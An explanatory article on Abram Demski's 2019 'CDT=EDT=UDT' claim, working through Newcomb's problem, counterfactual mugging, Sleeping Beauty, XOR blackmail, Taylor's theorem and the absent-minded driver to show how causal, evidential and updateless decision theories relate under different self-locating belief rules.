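# Demski's "CDT=EDT=UDT": do causal, evidential and updateless decision theory agree?

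## Three decision theories and the problems that divide them

"CDT=EDT=UDT" is a claim in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Abram Demski made it in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a January 2019 post on the Alignment Forum. He argued that the two standard rival theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), both lead to the same choices as updateless decision theory (UDT) if the agent reasons correctly about which of several indistinguishable situations it is in. Demski later marked the equation as incorrect. He no longer endorses the direction he advocated in the post, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

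The equation looks false because causal and evidential agents choose differently in some well-known problems, and in others both choose differently from an updateless agent.

### Acting on causes and acting on news

Agents of all three kinds maximise expected utility. They weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Write U for utility, a for an action and x for what the agent has observed:

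- EDT: choose the action a with the highest E(U | a, x).
- CDT: choose the action a with the highest E(U | do(a), x).

An evidential agent judges an action by how good it would be to learn that she had taken it, while a causal agent judges it by what it would cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines CDT using the do( ) notation from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. To evaluate do(a), the agent sets her action to a in her model of the world, recalculates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. Ordinary conditioning also changes her beliefs about whatever led up to the action.

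Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to one-box.

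Suppose an agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, the figure Wolfgang Schwarz uses in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If she is an evidential agent, she values one-boxing at 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two-boxing at 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so she one-boxes. A causal agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, because nothing she does now can alter them. If p is her probability that the box is full, she values one-boxing at 1,000,000p and two-boxing at 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she two-boxes whatever p is.

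One-boxers point out that they usually leave with a million. Two-boxers reasonably reply that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, so the agent can follow that advice without waiting to hear it. Schwarz compares rich one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy but did not get rich by flying business class. Philosophers have argued over the case for more than fifty years without reaching agreement.

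The two formulas give the same value whenever the action is correlated with the rest of the world only through its own effects. This resolves some apparent conflicts. Suppose a smoker believes that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. A naive evidential agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. But if the gene affects her choice only through the desire, she can notice the desire before she acts, and the act then gives her no further evidence about cancer. She may as well smoke, as a causal agent would. This argument, called the tickle defence, assumes that the agent knows her own state of mind. Demski's earlier argument that CDT and EDT agree relies on a similar assumption.

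EDT also cannot evaluate an action a to which the agent assigns probability zero, because calculating E(U | a) requires dividing by the probability of a. Yudkowsky and Soares drop such actions from consideration, with the odd result that an evidential agent who is certain she will two-box does so whatever the payoffs. Arguments about EDT therefore often assume that every available action has at least a small probability.

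### Counterfactual mugging

An evidential agent gets the million only if she cannot see whether it is in the box. If the opaque box is made transparent too, she takes both boxes when she sees the money, just as a causal agent does. The information harms her because she responds to it by taking both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that she would pay for a blindfold.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives a starker case. Omega, who is perfectly honest and an excellent predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay the $100 on tails. You had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again.

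An agent who updates on what she has learned gives tails probability 1, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. A causal agent refuses because handing over money cannot change how the coin landed. An evidential agent also refuses, even though she one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her paying would be strong evidence that Omega would have rewarded her on heads, but she now gives heads probability zero, so that reward adds nothing to the expected value of paying.

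Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one with the best expected result before any observation. Causal and evidential agents can both see this in advance and would agree to pay if asked then, but they refuse after losing the toss. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this work first appeared, calls this pattern dynamic inconsistency. Agents could avoid it by binding themselves beforehand (Nesov imagines a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing), but in his story nobody gets the chance.

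### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, removed the updating. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) he pictured the agent as a program S, which receives an input x containing all its memories and sense data and must return an output. The universe is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it, possibly in several places. The agent asks how the larger program would turn out if S returned a on input x:

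- UDT 1.0: on observing x, choose the a with the highest E(U | S(x) = a), using the prior probabilities.

The observation still determines which output the agent is choosing, but it does not change the weight of any branch. In Nesov's problem, returning "pay" on the input "tails" costs $100 in one half of the prior. In the other half it earns $10,000, because Omega's prediction depends on what S returns for that same input, so the updateless agent pays. Nesov did not specify how Omega predicts, but a version in which Omega simulates the agent will matter in Demski's argument.

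The answer depends on the prior. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated this with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse to pay Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about one third. An updateless agent relies on the probabilities she assigned before seeing the evidence, so a strange prior will lead her to act strangely, though this does not refute UDT.

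Dai's first version also had a flaw, which he fixed in 2010. Suppose Omega copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under UDT 1.0 the first copy considers only her own output, S(1), and has to guess what it implies about S(2). A and B are both worth nothing if she assumes the other copy will match her, and both worth $10 if she assumes the other copy will do the opposite. She is indifferent either way, so she breaks the tie, perhaps alphabetically, and picks A. The second copy reasons the same way about S(2) and also picks A, so they get nothing.

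UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing whole policies, where a policy assigns an action (or a probability of each action) to every possible observation:

| Output on seeing 1 | Output on seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Both copies work through this table before using their numbers. They break the tie between the last two rows in the same way, and only then does each look up her own entry. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. In the notation used here:

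- UDT 1.1: find the policy π* with the highest E(U | π) under the prior, then on observing x do π*(x).

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 lead to the same action in many problems, including counterfactual mugging. Demski wrote in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that version 1.1 ensures an agent "can hunt stag with itself", a reference to a game in which hunters catch the stag only if they all go after it. The UDT in his equation is version 1.0, and he marked the equation incorrect because of an objection about how well different agents coordinate with themselves.

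### Sleeping Beauty and the two rules for self-location

Causal and evidential agents update, so they can match an updateless agent only if something in their beliefs compensates for the updating. Demski looked for this compensation in self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where or when one is, or which of several copies one is. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty, the subject of Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

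"Halfers" answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because, over many repetitions, only a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga reached 1/3 by arguing that if Beauty learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so those two wakings are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, and she should consider heads and tails equally likely for a fair coin not yet tossed. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Monday, so all three wakings have probability 1/3.

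These answers come from two general rules. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent weights each possible situation by the expected number of times someone with her observation is in it, so a history with two matching wakings counts twice. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as this debate uses the term, she gives each history its ordinary probability and divides that probability equally among the matching instances within the history.

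| Situation | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |

SSA refers to more than one view, and these views disagree about what Beauty should believe when she learns that it is Monday. One kind of halfer rules out Tuesday and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises the probability of heads to 2/3. If Beauty reasons this way, she is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday she pays $6 for a ticket worth $12 on tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she pays $8 for a ticket worth $12 on heads. She has spent $14 and will get back $12 however the coin lands.

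The version meant here is "double halfing", in which Beauty applies the rule from scratch to her new observation. Each history now contains one waking that matches the observation, so each keeps its probability of 1/2, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Caspar Oesterheld, whose result supplied the evidential part of Demski's equation, described the same rule in the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, dividing the probability of the history by the number of instances of oneself in it. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) calls the general rule "generalized double halving" and pairs it with EDT. Its counterpart, "generalized thirding", corresponds to SIA.

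This bears on Newcomb's problem when the predictor works by simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. The agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation, so she is in Beauty's position, with one decision on heads and two on tails. Her probability of being the simulation is 1/4 by halfing and 1/3 by thirding. One-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is not. Even at 1/4, a causal agent who cares about the money the real agent will receive expects to gain ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 1,000 = $249,250 by one-boxing.

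Either rule leads her to one-box there, but in other cases her choice depends on which rule she uses. Suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet at every waking that wins her W dollars on heads and loses her L dollars on tails. On tails she gets the offer twice, and she answers the same way both times because she can't tell the wakings apart. Before the experiment, the expected value of accepting is ½W − ½(2L), so she should accept only if W is more than 2L.

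| Beauty's theory and rule | Value she gives to accepting | She accepts if |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | ⅓W − ⅔L | W > 2L |
| CDT with SSA | ½W − ½L | W > L |
| EDT with SIA | ⅓W − ⅔(2L) | W > 4L |
| EDT with SSA | ½W − ½(2L) | W > 2L |

A causal Beauty counts only the bet in front of her, so she needs beliefs that give the tails wakings extra weight. An evidential Beauty already counts both tails losses, because accepting now is evidence that she accepts at the other waking. With SIA, she would count the second waking twice. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, made the same pairing a decade before Demski's post, arguing that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

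## The earlier claim that two theories agree, and the case that undid it

Demski's 2019 claim that CDT=EDT=UDT grew out of an earlier claim that CDT=EDT. In the introduction to his series of posts *CDT=EDT?*, he recounts that in mid-2017 he reexamined his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causality and rejected them all. He also found that evidential agents did not always do what people claimed in problems like Newcomb's. Over the next year and a half, he argued that CDT and EDT are the same theory in the cases that matter most.

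### One model for both theories

Demski began by objecting that people compare the theories unfairly, giving the causal agent a causal diagram and the evidential agent a table of probabilities without checking that the diagram and table could describe the same situation. Demski gave both agents the same Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its "parents", the variables with arrows into it. The causal agent reads the arrows as causes, while the evidential agent ignores them and uses only the probabilities.

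In this net, the agent's observations feed into her epistemic state. Things she cannot observe, such as a gene or a program she shares with a simulation of herself, may also feed into it. Her epistemic state includes her decision, D, a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each available action. D alone determines the action, A.

To evaluate an action, a causal agent cuts the arrows into A and an evidential agent leaves them in place. Their results can differ only if the action carries news about something it does not cause. Let h stand for a possible state of all such things. For an agent who knows that her decision is d, the evidential value of an action a is

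E(U | d, a) = Σ P(h | d, a) × E(U | h, d, a), summing over every h.

But D is the only parent of A, so once she knows d, the action tells her nothing further about h. (Statisticians say that D "screens off" the action from h.) That makes P(h | d, a) equal to P(h | d), and therefore

E(U | d, a) = Σ P(h | d) × E(U | h, d, a) = E(U | d, do(a)).

Both agents now value every action equally. This is a stronger form of the tickle defence, which required the smoker to notice her desire. This agent has to notice only what she has decided.

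However, causal and evidential decision theory can agree with each other and still differ from updateless decision theory. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can tell which strategy the agent has settled on, but not what her private random number generator will produce. Given her strategy, she assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full, and p is the same whichever action the generator picks. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more than one-boxing to both an evidential and a causal agent. If she knew her strategy was mostly to one-box, she would think the box was probably full and would want to take both. The only stable strategy is to two-box as often as the rules of the model allow, whereas an updateless agent one-boxes.

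Demski knew this, and explained in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that he had claimed only that any problem the shared method handled badly called for updateless reasoning, not that the method did well. He thought he could keep his account of counterfactuals simple and leave the hard cases to a separate theory of updatelessness.

### What the proof assumes

Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)*, listed four assumptions behind the result. One is that the probabilities in the net fit its causal structure. If they don't, the two agents face different problems, and a difference between their choices proves nothing. Demski admitted that agents with limited reasoning power will have inconsistent beliefs, and that a defender of either theory could say these are exactly the cases that separate the two theories, but he set such cases aside.

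He also assumed epsilon exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least some small probability, so that an evidential agent can evaluate them all. (A causal agent does not need this, because she reasons from the structure of the net.) Exploring can be dangerous. Demski imagined doors of a particular shade of red that may hide monsters able to destroy the universe, and an agent can find out only by opening one. An agent who explores will eventually do so. If the doors are in fact harmless, an agent who refuses to explore may never learn it.

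Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* drops the assumption. It defines the missing conditional probabilities as the limit of those held by a sequence of agents who explore less and less. This gives every unused action an expected value, though not necessarily a sensible one. A commenter on Demski's post pointed out that the construction's conditions still allow agents to behave insanely with very small probability, and an action that nobody takes is that kind of rare event.

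The proof also requires self-knowledge, in that the agent must know D. A smoker who cannot detect her own inclinations learns something about her genes by lighting a cigarette, and then the two theories disagree again. The agent's strategy must also be ratifiable, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's term for a strategy that still looks best to her once she knows she has chosen it. Otherwise she would abandon it, and her beliefs about herself would be false.

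Some problems have no ratifiable single action. If an opponent wins by guessing which side of a penny you will show, knowing that you will show heads gives you a reason to show tails. Demski used mixed strategies because showing each side half the time is stable. He had not proved that a stable strategy always exists in his setting, and if none did, the theorem would be empty. He credited Taylor's results with showing that this degree of self-knowledge is possible. Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to make evidential agents act like causal ones where the two disagreed, so it is no great surprise that it brings the theories together.

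Demski called the remaining assumption the "shakiest". It requires that the decision be the action's only parent, so that the agent controls her own randomisation and nothing upstream correlates with it. A predictor who foresees even her random numbers violates this assumption. Her action is then evidence about the prediction even when she knows her strategy, so an evidential agent one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes.

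Clumsiness can have the same effect. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* considers a prisoner who may slip in carrying out his choice. He does not think slipping depends only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation, so knowing all of these cannot screen off a correlation between his action and the other prisoner's.

Demski replied that such examples usually have a causal arrow pointing the wrong way. An agent who experimented against a perfect predictor would find that the prediction matched her action every time, and would conclude that her action caused it. Once she reverses the arrow, she one-boxes under either theory. A commenter answered with the example of two copies of a deterministic agent that are far apart and have the same information. Their actions match perfectly, but they cannot each be an effect of the other.

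In response, Demski explained that by "CDT" he meant an improved version that uses *logical* causality, which lets an agent control what her exact copy does. This protects the theorem by changing one of the theories it compares. An ordinary causal theorist, who two-boxes because the prediction has already been made, has no reason to accept the change.

### A bet against the causal agent

Demski therefore looked for a reason why a causal agent *ought* to bring her expectations into line with the evidential ones. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, of October 2018, he proposed that experience should not be able to correct an agent's counterfactuals again and again in the same direction. His example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees your move before choosing. You always get 0, but the other move always "would have" earned 1. A causal agent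 ends up expecting ½ from each move and goes on getting nothing. If she could sit out for a sure ¼, she would still play, while an evidential agent would take the ¼. (Demski wrote that the evidential agent keeps playing, which must be a slip.)

A few months later, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he turned this kind of mistake into a guaranteed loss. The example is Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted where the agent will go and waits for her there. She can stay or run. Whichever she leans towards, the other looks safer, so a causal agent settles on even odds and expects to survive with probability ½. The bookmaker then makes two offers:

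- As part of the same act, she may pay 1 unit of utility for a ticket worth 3 if she survives. By her causal expectations this is worth ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she buys it.
- Immediately afterwards, before she sees anything new, she may accept 0.5 in return for paying 3 if she survives. She now conditions on what she has done, is certain that Death is waiting, and accepts.

The two payments of 3 cancel out, so she loses 0.5 whatever happens, even though she can foresee the second offer. When she first decides, she values the second offer at 0.5 − ½ × 3 = −1, but the bookmaker will make it whether or not she holds the ticket, so buying the ticket still looks 0.5 better than not buying it.

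Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, objected that the trick does not work in every case where causal and evidential expectations differ. Suppose that going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The agent prefers left, so if she goes right, it is almost certainly because a ray has scrambled her circuits. The causal value of going right is therefore about −10, and the evidential value is about −1,010. To exploit the gap, the bookmaker has to get her to go right, perhaps by charging 1 for a ticket that pays 12 if she goes right unharmed. But going right is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which makes it the sensible choice, so it is no longer evidence of a ray and the gap disappears.

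Demski answered that the bets could be too small to change the agent's choice. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million and the chance of exploring is one in a billion. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 if she goes right and a ray hits her. The ticket is worth about two millionths to her. While deciding, she accepts a tenth of a millionth in return for paying 2 in the same event. The two payments of 2 cancel, so she loses nine tenths of a millionth whether or not the event happens.

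This reply is less convincing than the original example. The second offer looks like free money to any agent who is heading left, causal or evidential, since she would never have to pay out, so the bets do not single out the causal agent. Demski replaced the argument with a revised one in 2020. Even at the time he was unsure how much a Dutch book should count, since both theories are dynamically inconsistent in other ways. The loss also shrinks in proportion to the probability of the action, and disappears if the agent never takes it.

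### Blackmail by a truthful predictor

XOR blackmail showed why actions that an agent never takes were a weak point of the whole programme. A homeowner fears that her house has termites. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000. He explains that he sends such letters only when exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on reading the letter.

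| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter | Letter, and she loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter | No letter |

An evidential agent who has received the letter pays, because paying is strong evidence that the house is sound. A causal agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Refusing is the better policy when judged in advance, because the risk of termites is the same under both policies and an agent who pays sometimes loses $1,000 as well.

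Each agent can be right about the action she takes while they disagree about the action she doesn't take, which neither her experience nor a bookmaker will ever test. Demski called this a "major caveat", and accepted that causal and evidential agents might take quite different actions even when their expectations agreed for everything they actually did. In a note he added to his proof, he described XOR blackmail as a counterexample in spirit, though his framework could not represent it. He had expected to dismiss any such case on the grounds that an agent who cannot learn a causal relation by experiment has no good reason to believe in it. But in this case the belief that paying does not affect the termites seemed to be more than wishful thinking.

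Demski first classed XOR blackmail with counterfactual mugging, as a problem that calls for updateless reasoning. On this view, the predictor in effect shows a copy of the agent a letter that may never have been sent, so the agent should either reason updatelessly or doubt her senses. He remarked in passing that these two responses "can be equivalent".

### Two full boxes

Demski says that XOR blackmail almost made him give up his view, but that he went on holding it, perhaps because nothing in that problem forces an action to have probability zero. A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes does force this. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, the small box holds $100 and the large one $1,000. Omega first runs a perfect simulation of the agent, in which she sees both boxes full. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega gives the real agent the same two full boxes. If the simulated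 agent takes both, the real agent finds the large box empty. The problem is whether an agent who sees two full boxes should take only the large one or both.

A real agent who sees a full large box is certain to take only that box, since otherwise it would be empty. Two-boxing in front of a full box therefore has probability zero. (Demski wrote "one-boxing" here, apparently by mistake.) Exploration does not change this. If the agent two-boxes at random in one round out of a hundred, the perfect simulation does so in the same rounds, so the real large box is empty in those rounds. However long she plays, she never finds out what happens when she takes both boxes while the large one is full, so she can believe anything about that case without contradicting her experience.

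Demski often preferred to implement exploration as a rule against taking any action that the agent is too confident she will take. The result is stranger, because an agent who sees the full box is certain that she will one-box, so the rule forces her to two-box. Demski had expected his approach to recommend two-boxing and had planned to blame this on the lack of updateless reasoning, but he found the exploration rule "a really weird reason" to two-box.

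Some would defend two-boxing here. Schwarz, in a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, recalls the standard view that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. On that view, the agent who takes two full boxes chooses correctly, and she is just unlucky that Omega rewards people who would choose otherwise.

The agent's reasoning troubled Demski. The agent ought to expect that if she two-boxes, she will never be in this situation in the real world, but she cannot reach that conclusion by conditioning on her action or by exploring. In the Bayes net, she can update on an observation only by treating it as true, so once she sees a full box, she gives probability 1 to its being full.

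The natural remedy is to let the agent be unsure whether she is real or simulated, as in the coin-tossing version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose she cares about the money the real agent receives, and expects the real agent to take only the large box and find it full.

| Who she is | Result of one-boxing | Result of two-boxing | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated agent | The real agent finds a full large box and gets $1,000 | The real agent finds it empty and gets $100 | $900 |
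| The real agent | $1,000 | $1,100 | −$100 |

At even odds, one-boxing is better by ½ × 900 − ½ × 100 = $400, and it remains better as long as her probability of being the simulation is above one in ten. She makes the updateless choice even though she has updated on what she saw and has considered only what her action causes.

Cooper and colleagues trace the idea back to Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. It is easiest to accept when the predictor actually runs a simulation, as Omega does here. For other predictors, Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps treat anything certain to act exactly as she does as though it were a copy of her, which is a much larger assumption.

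Demski saw no good reason to limit this remedy to cases in which some action has probability zero. If an agent may doubt a full box, she may also doubt the coin in counterfactual mugging, where no action need have probability zero, and the doubt changes her answer there too. He also came to think that his Dutch book supported a different conclusion. It counted against CDT for one kind of dynamic inconsistency, but causal and evidential agents both suffer from others, and an argument from dynamic consistency leads more directly to UDT than to EDT. He had prided himself on representing decision problems carefully, but concluded that he had really been insisting on Bayes nets. In 2016, Taylor had published a different representation that builds in an agent's doubt about where she is.

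## January 2019: adding updateless theory to the equation

Jessica Taylor's main result is the title of her 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. Demski had often thought about her framework without seeing it as an objection to his own. In January 2019 he based a new equation on her framework, CDT=EDT=UDT, with updateless decision theory as the third term.

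### Taylor's model

In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the world is always in one of a set of states. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This repeats until the world reaches a terminal state. Each terminal state has a utility. Taylor assumed that the expected number of steps is finite.

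The agent remembers nothing from earlier steps. Her policy π gives the probability π(a | x) of each action a based only on her current observation x. If two states produce the same observation, she cannot tell them apart and chooses each action with the same probability in both. The model is "Cartesian" because it separates the agent from the world, which she affects only through her actions. If a predictor simulates her, the simulation is another state in which she has to act.

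Computer scientists call nearly the same thing a memoryless POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). They had mostly studied how an agent could learn to act well in an unknown environment, whereas Taylor's agent already knows how its environment works.

Taylor's theorem uses two quantities, both of which depend on π:

- Q(s, a) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s this once and following π from then on.
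- N(s) is the expected number of visits to state s.

An agent who observes x must be in one of the states that produce x. Under SIA, her probability of being in state s is N(s) divided by the total expected visits to all of those states. A causal agent with these beliefs prefers the action with the highest score

Σ N(s) × Q(s, a), summing over every state s that produces x.

Taylor left out the division by total visits, which would scale every action's score equally. Leaving it out avoids dividing by zero when x never occurs.

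A policy is *locally optimal*, or a "CDT+SIA policy", if, for every observation, each action it ever takes has the highest score. Like ratifiability, local optimality is a test for policies. It does not tell the agent how to find a policy, because she needs one in mind to calculate N and Q.

### Why the best policy passes the test

Suppose an agent who observes x sometimes takes action b, although action a has a higher score. Let her move a small amount of probability, ε, from b to a. On each visit to a state s that produces x, this changes her expected utility by ε × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]. She visits s an average of N(s) times, so the total change is approximately

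ε × Σ N(s) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

The approximation ignores the chance that the change affects two visits in the same run, which is of order ε² and negligible for small ε. The sum is positive because a has the higher score, so the new policy is better and the old one was not ex ante optimal. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore locally optimal.

The proof also shows why a causal agent needs SIA. She evaluates one visit at a time, so her beliefs must give more weight to states she visits more often. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) makes this point about Sleeping Beauty.

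The converse of the theorem is false. A policy can pass the test because no single departure from it would help, even though making two at once would. Taylor compared this to Nash equilibria in cooperative games, where players with a common goal can get stuck in a poor arrangement that none of them can improve alone.

A commenter on her post pointed out that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of the theorem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

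### Oesterheld's result for evidential agents

Caspar Oesterheld asked in a comment under Taylor's post whether something similar held for EDT with SSA, and showed that it did. An evidential agent who considers taking action a on observing x assumes that she takes a every time she observes x. Let π′ be the policy that does this and otherwise matches π. Let h be a complete history of the world, and n(h) the number of times x occurs in it. Under SSA, her probability of being at one particular occurrence of x in h is

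[P(h | π′) / P(x | π′)] × 1/n(h),

where P(x | π′) is the probability that x occurs at least once. To find the expected utility of a, she multiplies this by the utility of h and adds up the results for every occurrence in every history. Each history contributes n(h) equal terms, each containing the factor 1/n(h), so the division among instances cancels out. This leaves

Σ P(h | π′) × U(h) / P(x | π′), summing over every history h that contains x.

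The denominator is the same for every action, because her response to x cannot affect whether she observes x a first time. Adding histories without x to the sum does not change the ranking, since their contribution does not depend on a either. She therefore ranks actions by the ex ante value of the policies they produce, with her responses to all other observations held fixed. An ex ante optimal policy passes this test too. The converse again fails, because several policies may pass when there is more than one possible observation.

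### The equation applied to counterfactual mugging

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski combined the two results:

CDT+SIA = EDT+SSA = UDT 1.0.

On this view, the right theory of self-locating belief depends on whether one prefers CDT or EDT. Demski's title, "CDT=EDT=UDT", is the equation without the self-locating rules.

Demski named counterfactual mugging as a problem where the new view differs from his old one, but he did not work through the calculation. To put it in Taylor's model, suppose Omega simulates the agent whenever the coin lands heads. The simulated agent hears that the coin landed tails and that Omega wants $100. If she pays, Omega gives the real agent $10,000. On tails, Omega asks the real agent for the $100.

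| Who she is | Coin | Probability under SIA | Probability under SSA | Final payoff if she pays | Final payoff if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated agent | Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | $10,000 | $0 |
| The real agent | Tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | −$100 | $0 |

She hears "tails" exactly once however the coin lands, so the two rules give the same probabilities. For a causal agent, paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. An evidential agent makes the same calculation, because neither history contains another instance of her that her action could be evidence about. Refusing is worth nothing, so both agents pay, and $4,950 is also the value of the paying policy before the toss. Both agents refused in the original version, but here they update only on *hearing* "tails", which they would also hear in a simulation if the coin landed heads.

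The two calculations differ if Omega also runs the simulation when the coin lands tails, but ignores the result. The agent then hears "tails" once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

- With SIA, each of the three situations has probability 1/3. A causal agent expects to gain ⅓ × 10,000 + ⅓ × 0 − ⅓ × 100 = $3,300 by paying. The expected number of times she hears "tails" is 1.5, and 1.5 × 3,300 = $4,950.
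- With SSA, the single situation on heads has probability 1/2 and the two on tails have 1/4 each. An evidential agent counts the $100 loss in both tails situations, as Beauty did with her bets. She values paying at ½ × 10,000 − ¼ × 100 − ¼ × 100 = $4,950.

Both results depend on the simulation being a copy of the agent with the same observation and policy. Taylor acknowledged that someone has to make this choice when translating a problem into her model. If Omega predicts without simulating the agent, the model has no second place where the agent could be. Taylor also did not know how to extend her analysis to an agent who simulates the predictor.

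The simulated agent must also care about the final payoff. In Taylor's model she does, because Taylor attaches utility to the end of the whole history. Cooper and colleagues assume the same when their simulated agent one-boxes for the real agent's benefit. If the agent cared only about money she received herself, paying would be worth ½ × 0 − ½ × 100 = −$50, and she would refuse under either theory.

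### The absent-minded driver

Counterfactual mugging is an easy case for the equation because the agent acts only once in each history. In Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem, the agent may act twice. She drives toward two intersections that look identical, and at the second she cannot remember passing the first. She gets 0 for exiting at the first, 4 for exiting at the second, and 1 for continuing past both.

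If she continues with probability p at each intersection, her expected payoff before setting out is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, so she does best by randomising.

Now suppose she is a causal agent with SIA who is at an intersection and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any other. She always visits the first intersection and visits the second with probability 2/3, so she assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. If she is at the first and continues, her expected payoff is ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2.

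| Action now | At the first (3/5) | At the second (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The two actions are tied, so she has no reason to abandon her policy. Continuing would look better if she exited more often, and exiting would look better if she exited less often.

In the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Oesterheld worked through the calculation for an evidential driver who uses SSA. A history in which she exits at the second intersection has probability p(1 − p). It contains two instances of her, so she gives each of them half of that probability. Each instance has a payoff of 4, so together they contribute 4p(1 − p). The history in which she passes both intersections contributes p² in the same way. Her total is the same as before she set out, so she also chooses p = 2/3. Oesterheld noted that Briggs and Schwarz had already made this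 point about the driver. His own result extended it to problems with several different observations.

Pairing EDT with SIA goes wrong here, as it did for Sleeping Beauty. The narrator of *the absent minded variations*, a short story on LessWrong, calculates how likely he is to be at each intersection if he continues with probability p, then looks for the p with the highest expected payoff. This counts the second intersection twice, once in his beliefs and again when he chooses a single p for both intersections. He settles on p ≈ 0.53 and calculates an expected payoff of about 1.67, but the expected payoff judged from the start is only 1.28. In the comments, Taylor explained that her condition requires each action to be best *given* the policy, which is different from requiring the policy to maximise that expectation.

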